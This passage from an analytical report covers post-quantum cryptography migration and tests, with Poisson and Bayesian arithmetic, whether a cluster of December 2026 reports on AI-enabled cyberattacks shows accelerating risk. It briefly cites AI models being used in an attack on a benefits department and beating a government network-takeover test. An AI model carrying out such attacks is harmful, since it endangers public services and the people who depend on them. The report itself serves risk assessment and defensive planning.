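For most organisations, the speed of the migration depends on suppliers. A small firm cannot add ML-KEM to its cloud service or its door locks. Horne suggested asking cloud providers about their plans. Hurst suggests having a vendor demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own updates. If the change requires a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. The eight companies that backed the warning can help a great deal, since they make widely used browsers and operating systems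 and run many of the servers these connect to.

Key agreement is easier to replace than signatures. Valsorda and Hurst both advise starting with a hybrid, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that operators stay protected if either one turns out to be weak. The NSA previously discouraged hybrids, but its new guidance allows them.

Signatures take longer because they depend on chains of trust. A computer trusts a few root certificates and uses them to verify all the others. Adding a stronger root does not protect the computer while it still trusts the old one, because an attacker who can forge the old root's signature can still deceive it. The operator has to remove the old root from every device, and a single forgotten printer may stop working when the other devices switch to the new root.

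Where ML-DSA is not yet available, operators can use 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 in the meantime. But larger RSA and elliptic-curve keys do not protect against quantum attacks (NSA, 2024), so these operators will have to migrate twice. That is worthwhile if the temporary change takes weeks and the permanent one takes years.

The last step is testing, and operators in a hurry may give it too little time. Post-quantum keys and signatures are larger, and old equipment may reject them. An operator can switch a small share of connections first and watch for failures, but any server that still accepts the old method will keep using it with some clients.

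Operators should also practise changing algorithms, because they will probably have to do it again. The NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 told those who had not done so to save their money for post-quantum methods. If Valsorda is right, some organisations that followed the 2005 advice are now worse off than those that ignored it. The British NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes the ability to swap algorithms part of the migration.

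### Where banks and industrial operators will be slow

A bank can change its website and app fairly quickly, because it runs the servers and its customers' browsers update themselves. Making an inventory of its encryption will take longer, especially if it has bought other banks and inherited their software. Changing payments between banks takes longer still, because both banks need the new method before either can drop the old one. Cards and cash machines contain keys that a bank normally changes only when it replaces the hardware. If a bank began issuing post-quantum cards in January 2028 and each old card lasted four years, the last old card would expire at the end of 2031, a year after the British deadline for priority systems.

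Industrial operators have less to fear from recordings. Many controllers send readings unencrypted, and readings such as the depth of a water tank are rarely sensitive an hour later. The main risk for these operators is a forged update or login. A controller may check updates with a key that its maker fixed in the chip, so the operator cannot change the method without replacing the device. A utility that buys such a controller this month and keeps it for 20 years will still depend on that key in 2046. The NSA's list already includes separate methods for signing device software, LMS and XMSS, which do not rely on lattices.

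Slow connections are another obstacle. An ML-DSA signature at the strength the NSA requires is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. Over a radio link at 9,600 bits a second, sending one takes nearly four seconds instead of less than a tenth of a second, which could be too long for a pumping station that identifies itself with every message. The utility could put a newer gateway in front of the old controllers and migrate the gateway first. An attacker with a forged update would then have to get it through the gateway.

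## Does a run of bad news show that risk is accelerating?

The American encryption statement was the fifth alarming report in three days. On Monday 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that attackers had used AI against the department that pays the country's benefits and pensions. On Tuesday AISI published the Zero Energy results, and the press reported that AI had found more than 1,300 weaknesses in government software. On Wednesday a British bank regulator and three American agencies warned about encryption.

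Anyone who read all five reports might feel that the danger was growing faster than before. Whether they should believe this depends on how often five such reports would arrive together even if it were not, and on how many separate observations the reports are based on.

### The attack on the benefits department

In late November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's highest-spending government department, took its online services down as a precaution after somebody tried to get into its systems. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) dates the incident to Thursday 26 November. *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian, puts the shutdown on the Friday. According to *DWP restores universal credit online platform...* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the website for universal credit,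 a benefit that millions of people claim, came back after six days, but pension and disability services stayed offline.

Burnham first said that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools, then said later in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street kept to the first, weaker claim. Martin notes that the government has not said who attacked, which agency detected the use of AI, or whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself.

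Speed is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary attack scripts also work much faster than people. Investigators may have better evidence, such as signs that the attacker's software adapted to each failure, but they have not published it. Other operators can learn more from the outage. The websites were down for several days and people could not make new claims online, but claimants were not left without money, because existing payments continued and phone lines and Jobcentres stayed open.

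### Project Dromos

Two pilot programmes, which the UK government calls Project Dromos, used AI to search 548 code repositories (stores of program code) in 18 departments and found 1,352 weaknesses. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the government fixed all the critical ones, saw no sign that attackers had used any of them, and added £24 million to extend the work. The government has not published how many were serious, so outsiders cannot judge from the total how exposed the departments were.

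*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes the first pilot. Over a month, teams from nine organisations ran frontier models on code that the government had already made public. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, each challenging the previous one's conclusions, and then had a person check every line. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had models work out whether the weaknesses found could combine into an attack. The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding. Departments already knew about some of these and had other protections in place.

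One critical flaw was in the automation used to manage the code for an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change, and the automation would run part of the comment as a command. The usual checks on proposals from strangers didn't apply, because the comment, not the proposal, triggered the automation. An attacker could have stolen access keys and perhaps changed the code.

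The centre also found that many models scanned code about as well as the best ones when the surrounding software was good. This is worrying because attackers could read the same public code, and a delay in getting the best model would not have slowed them much. In November, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the security company ControlPlane had separately found leaked credentials and other flaws in such code.

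None of the Dromos figures were new in December. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the first findings on 15 June. The minister for AI gave Parliament the total of 1,352 on 12 October (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), seven weeks before a spokesperson confirmed it to Reuters. The December stories singled out a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government service. That flaw sounds very much like the comment flaw from the first pilot.

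### The bank regulator's remarks

Katharine Braddick runs the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reports that Braddick urged these firms to make contingency plans for weaknesses in cryptography, because advances in AI have made long-term security programmes less certain. The deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography stayed the same.

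Two days later, PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the Bank had told lenders on 2 December to make that move as soon as possible. This was probably all or part of the same message, so a reader who saw both articles could easily have counted it twice.

A contingency plan takes much less time than a migration. A bank that needs five years to replace its encryption could decide within weeks which connections it would close, and how it would confirm large payments, if an encryption method suddenly failed. Braddick's advice is therefore useful even though it came with no new finding about encryption.

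### How often five reports arrive together

Suppose alarming reports arrive independently, at an average of λ a week. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events, gives the chance of five or more in a given week:

**p = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)**

The chance of at least one such week in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^52.

| Average reports a week | Five or more in a given week | At least one such week in a year |
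|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 2 | 5% | 94% |
| 4.5 | 47% | Almost certain |

The table uses fixed calendar weeks, but people notice a run of bad news whichever day it starts. If any seven days in a row count, the yearly chance of such a run is roughly 47% instead of 17% at an average of one report a week. The December reports were even closer together. At an average of one report a week, five would fall within some three-day stretch in only about 4% of years, compared with about 56% at two a week.

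The usual rate therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on what the reader counts. The Record listed its recent short items beside Martin's article. Seven of the items from 20 to 30 November were about attacks, breaches or flaws that attackers were already using, with victims including FIFA, a Japanese power company and the West Virginia legislature. That is about 4.5 a week from one outlet, so a week with five is ordinary by this standard. Official warnings about AI are rarer, but nobody seems to have published a count of them.

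Picking these five reports after the event is also a problem. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that Canada made a similar claim on the same day as Burnham, about AI in a breach of its export-permit system. Including that claim would have brought the total to six.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a cluster that could easily be chance is some evidence of acceleration if each report is more likely when risk is accelerating. Suppose a planner starts with a 30% belief that it is, which is odds of 3 to 7. If each report is twice as likely when the belief is true, each one doubles the odds. After five independent reports they are

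**3/7 × 2⁵ ≈ 13.7, or a probability of 93%**

The odds should double only when a report adds new evidence. A second newspaper would repeat the first one's story whether or not risk was accelerating, so the repeat should not change the odds. If only two of the five reports are independent, the odds double twice and the probability is 63%.

| Independent reports | Each twice as likely if risk is accelerating | Each 1.2 times as likely |
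|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 52% |
| 3 | 77% | 43% |
| 2 | 63% | 38% |

The right-hand column may be more accurate for some of these reports. OpenAI's models would probably have beaten Zero Energy in 2026 or 2027 even if progress had stayed steady, so the result isn't strong evidence of acceleration. Dromos found weaknesses that had been in the code for some time, and the number found depends on how many repositories the teams searched.

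### Which of the five depend on one another

| Report | What somebody observed | Links to the other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits attack | An attempted break-in in late November | The NCSC and the centre that ran the first Dromos pilot are investigating it |
| Zero Energy | AISI's tests, some from mid-November | The NCSC reviewed the design |
| Project Dromos | Code scans completed by 12 October | AISI and NCSC specialists helped with the first pilot |
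| Bank regulator | No new finding reported | Same subject as the American statement |
| American encryption statement | Discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic in recent months | OpenAI also made the models that beat Zero Energy |

The benefits attack and AISI's test network are separate facts despite the shared staff, since the attack would have happened whether or not AISI had built the network. But officials who work together may also interpret events the same way. Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, reports that Burnham told MPs "We're at the tipping point" and cited a warning from AISI that AI could advance faster than people can control it. A day later AISI published Zero Energy. Treating Burnham's general warning and AISI's as two expert opinions would count AISI twice.

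The two encryption reports are harder to separate. Business Quarter's article is timestamped 1.20 pm in London, early morning in Washington, so Braddick may not have been reacting to the American statement. But the regulator could have known about the discoveries in advance, or the remarks and the statement could have had a common cause. On 1 December, PYMNTS's *AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice* (2026) was already connecting AI's recent mathematical results with bank security. Either way, Braddick's remarks add little to what the American agencies said about the strength of encryption.

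That leaves three recent observations: the benefits attack, the Zero Energy result and the cryptographic discoveries. If each is twice as likely when risk is accelerating as when it isn't, the planner's belief rises from 30% to 77%. The last two may both come from one improvement in the leading companies' models, and a planner who counts them as one observation gets 63%. The published evidence that AI played a part in the benefits attack is so weak that even 63% looks too high.

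### What else puts bad news in the same week

Governments often coordinate their warnings deliberately. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026), a warning from the heads of five national cyber agencies, came out on 22 June. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued a statement supporting it. If all five agencies had done the same, readers would have seen six documents based on one shared judgement. Joint publication makes sense when the aim is to get managers to act, but it makes the number of warnings a poor measure of danger.

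News attention has a similar effect. After an attack on a government department, editors look for related stories and officials have to answer questions. That probably explains why a figure from October became news again five days after the benefits attack. Follow-up stories make clusters much more common. If one event happens a week on average and each produces one report, 0.4% of weeks have at least five reports. If each event produces two reports, three events are enough to reach five, and the share rises to 8%.

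Readers tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can remember examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A week of headlines about one subject gives them plenty to remember. Some headlines are also easy to misread. Global News' *If AI cracks encryption* describes something that might happen, but a hurried reader could think it already had.

Disclosure rules can bunch reports too. American banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). One breach at a supplier that serves 50 banks could produce 50 notices in two days, although most would not be public at first. New rules can also raise the totals permanently. Britain is considering how essential services should report near misses (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).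 If a country with ten serious incidents a month also began counting 40 near misses, its monthly total would rise from 10 to 50 even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Companies that sell protection have a reason to comment on every incident. After the benefits attack, Louis Mosley of the data company Palantir said that AI models find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can catch them. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Palantir has more than £600 million in contracts with the health service, the Ministry of Defence and British police forces. Mosley may be right, but he gave no new evidence about the attack, so a planner should not count an article about his comment as another report.

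### The case for taking the cluster seriously

All these explanations are compatible with risk that really is rising, because more frequent attacks also produce more clusters. If reports average two a week, a given week is 14 times as likely to have at least five as it would be if they averaged one. Someone who started with a 30% belief in the higher rate, and had chosen the week in advance, should move to 86%. But most people notice a week because it was bad, so they should compare the chances of seeing at least one such week in a year, which are 94% at the higher rate and 17% at the lower. That moves the 30% to 70%. Even a higher rate doesn't show that risk is accelerating, because the rate could have doubled once and then stayed the same.

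Evidence from outside the cluster also points to a rising rate. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC said AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Shortly before the benefits attack, it reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but stressed that they relied on known weaknesses. An official who sees many more incidents than the public does may have good reason to worry about a week that looks ambiguous from outside.

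Waiting for proof is costly because the counts needed to show acceleration take years to collect, and operators have to decide before then. They can compare the cost of acting now with what it would save. Suppose that acting this month instead of next year would save an organisation £100,000 in expected losses if risk is accelerating, and nothing if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

**probability of acceleration > cost of acting now / £100,000**

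If isolating a system early costs an extra £20,000, the organisation needs a probability above 20% to justify it. The planner's starting belief of 30% is enough, whatever the answer to the argument about clusters. If replacing equipment early costs an extra £80,000, the threshold is 80%. The organisation would go ahead at 93%, the figure for five independent reports, but not at 77% or 63%. Double counting therefore does most harm when a decision is expensive and hard to reverse.

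The press repeated old figures from Dromos that week, but AISI's test and the cryptographic discoveries were new. They gave operators reasons to check their alarms and list the encryption they use, so dismissing the whole week as hype would also be a mistake.

### Judging a new report

A planner can take four steps before changing a schedule because of a new report.

1. Write down what somebody observed, and when. In the benefits attack, investigators saw an attempted break-in and unusually fast activity, and inferred from these that AI was involved. With Dromos, checking the date would have been enough to show that the figures were seven weeks old.
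2. Check whether the observation is independent of those already counted. This means following the story back to the first document and looking for the same test, company, agency or number. If it is a repeat, the odds stay where they were.
3. Decide which term of the preparation margin it changes, and by how many months. Zero Energy showed that F had reached zero for taking over a network like AISI's from the inside. Braddick's remarks do not change F, D or A, but they could lead a bank to prepare a stopgap with a much shorter P than a full migration. If the report doesn't change any term, the schedule can stay as it is.
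4. Write down what would count against the claim, and set a date to look for it. If the DWP investigation finds only a stolen password and an ordinary script, the planner should remove the attack from the evidence about AI. A claim that attacks are accelerating would look weaker if the NCSC's count of serious incidents stayed flat for a year while its counting method stayed the same.
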